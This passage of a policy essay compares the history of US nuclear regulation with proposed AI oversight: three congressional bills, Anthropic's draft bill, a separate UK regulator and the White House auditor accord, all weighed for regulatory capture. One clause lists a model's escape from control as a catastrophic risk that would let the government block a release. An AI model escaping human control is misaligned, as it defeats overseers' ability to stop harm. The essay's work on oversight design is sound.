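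But most of the old regulatory staff moved to the new commission and brought their rules and habits with them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived and that the commission had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single head, which would have brought the agency closer to what Bernstein wanted, but Congress kept the five commissioners.

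A later case shows how a regulator can hesitate to use an undisputed power. In the autumn of 2001 the commission's staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to close it by the end of the year for inspection. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the delay. The company had also given the commission misleading information, so the commission's reluctance to act doesn't fully explain the delay.

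The same commission could be severe. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Many people in the industry think it has been too strict and blame it for the small number of new American reactors.

The split therefore removed one serious conflict of interest, but the regulators still depended on companies for information and worried about the companies' costs. The split also didn't protect the commission from the executive. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

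For AI, this is stronger evidence against combining promotion with testing than against giving a tester powers. CAISI has no powers, but it already combines the two jobs to some extent. It tests the companies' models and is also their main point of contact in government, and its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, lists innovation before standards. Giving it the power to approve models without moving its other duties to another body would make it quite similar to the old AEC.

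### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing. The table compares them with the White House's voluntary accord with developers.

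| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Hold on the tester it removes | Hold it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | Commerce secretary | Refusing access | The verifier's need for clients |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The regulator, whose approval comes first | Releasing a model without a test | Pressure over each approval |
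| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce secretary | Refusing access, and fees | Daily closeness to the developer |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | The company | None | The audit fee |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is closest to Ball's plan. Fathom (2026), an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. But the bill would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, whereas Ball would have kept it voluntary.

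The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The secretary's final order would expire after 90 days unless a new finding justified renewing it.

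This would end the developer's power to refuse a test, but the verifier would still want its contract renewed. The bill addresses this with a yearly GAO report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. GAO could identify a problem this way but couldn't replace a verifier.

The July bill would also require large developers to publish a redacted version of a yearly compliance audit and send the report to the federal attorney general and any state attorney general who had asked for such reports. These officials could seek fines of up to $1 million a day. Adams's disclosure remedies depended on someone outside the triangle having the power to act, and the bill would give state attorneys general that power.

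The same bill addressed political control by making the secretary's order the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to give reasons, tell Congress and defend the order in court if the developer challenged it. A private request from a White House aide to hold back a model on those grounds would no longer have a lawful basis. However, the secretary would also appoint the official who licensed the verifiers, and that official would not have the protection of Senate confirmation, as the Pentagon's weapons tester does.

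Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set the strictest condition on releases, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. If the developers paid these monitors, who chose them would matter a great deal. Ball's chokepoint argument is strongest against this bill, because anyone wanting to delay a product would know which office to lobby.

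The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The developer could not gain leverage over these evaluators through fees or by threatening to withhold the model. But they would work among its staff every day, the situation in which Kwak's cultural capture is most likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also keeps inspectors at the plants it regulates, normally moves them within seven years, but AI evaluators might need to move much sooner.

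The draft's timetable is another problem. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. For more than a year, the government could stop a model without having inspectors to advise whether it should. If the secretary had a grudge against one company, there would be less evidence to challenge an order against it.

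### A developer writes its own bill

Anthropic has meanwhile given Congress its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. It would also let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

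People who think legal powers invite capture can cite this draft, because a developer was helping to define the power before it existed. But the thresholds alone are weak evidence of capture, because the July FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger, used nearly the same figures for deaths and damage. Politico also noted that Anthropic's language resembles California's existing AI laws, and Anthropic says it has advocated these policies openly since June.

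The payment rule is more worrying. It would stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to write one.

### A separate regulator in Britain

British ministers have been cautious about new powers. In April 2026 a minister was asked about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive abilities, and replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Hansard. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

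In November a House of Commons committee used its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) to argue for a regulator separate from UK AISI. Separating the two would let UK AISI keep some of the trust it has as an adviser, much as NASA collects pilots' reports of their mistakes while the FAA inspects the planes. The people who find a flaw would also not have to decide whether to delay a launch.

Separating the regulator from UK AISI would do little to reduce the institute's dependence on developers for access to models unless the regulator could also require developers to submit them. If it could, developers would lose their strongest means of influencing the institute, but their engineers might treat UK AISI as the regulator's informant. The regulator would also depend on UK AISI's judgement, because few other British officials could check its findings. A developer that had influenced UK AISI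 would therefore influence the regulator without approaching the regulator directly.

British law also can't address everything that interrupted access in September. If the US government asked OpenAI to withhold a model from UK AISI, a British regulator could at most keep the model off the British market, which OpenAI might accept for a few weeks.

### Auditors by 31 December

While Congress debates, the Trump administration is relying on the companies to hire their own auditors. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the administration's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan for self-regulation based on internal controls and independent audits.

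On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force set dates for safety oversight. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until the end of the year to set up its own safety-monitoring team and to hire an outside auditor who will also check its models. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January.

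An outside auditor who works with a company for months could still be useful, because they can see much more than its finished models. A company that hires a serious auditor also makes it awkward for a rival to hire a weak one.

But the arrangement leaves developers with all their leverage over CAISI and UK AISI, and may add to it. A company that already has an auditor can more easily refuse a government test and tell customers that someone independent has checked its models. The auditor would be in the same position as the Gujarat auditors before the experiment, because the company it checks would choose and pay it.

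The companies could change that without waiting for Congress. The six could pay equal shares into a fund, and someone outside the industry could assign the auditors at random and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would be far easier to organise for six companies than it was for 473 Indian factories. A company could still leave, but it would have to do so publicly.
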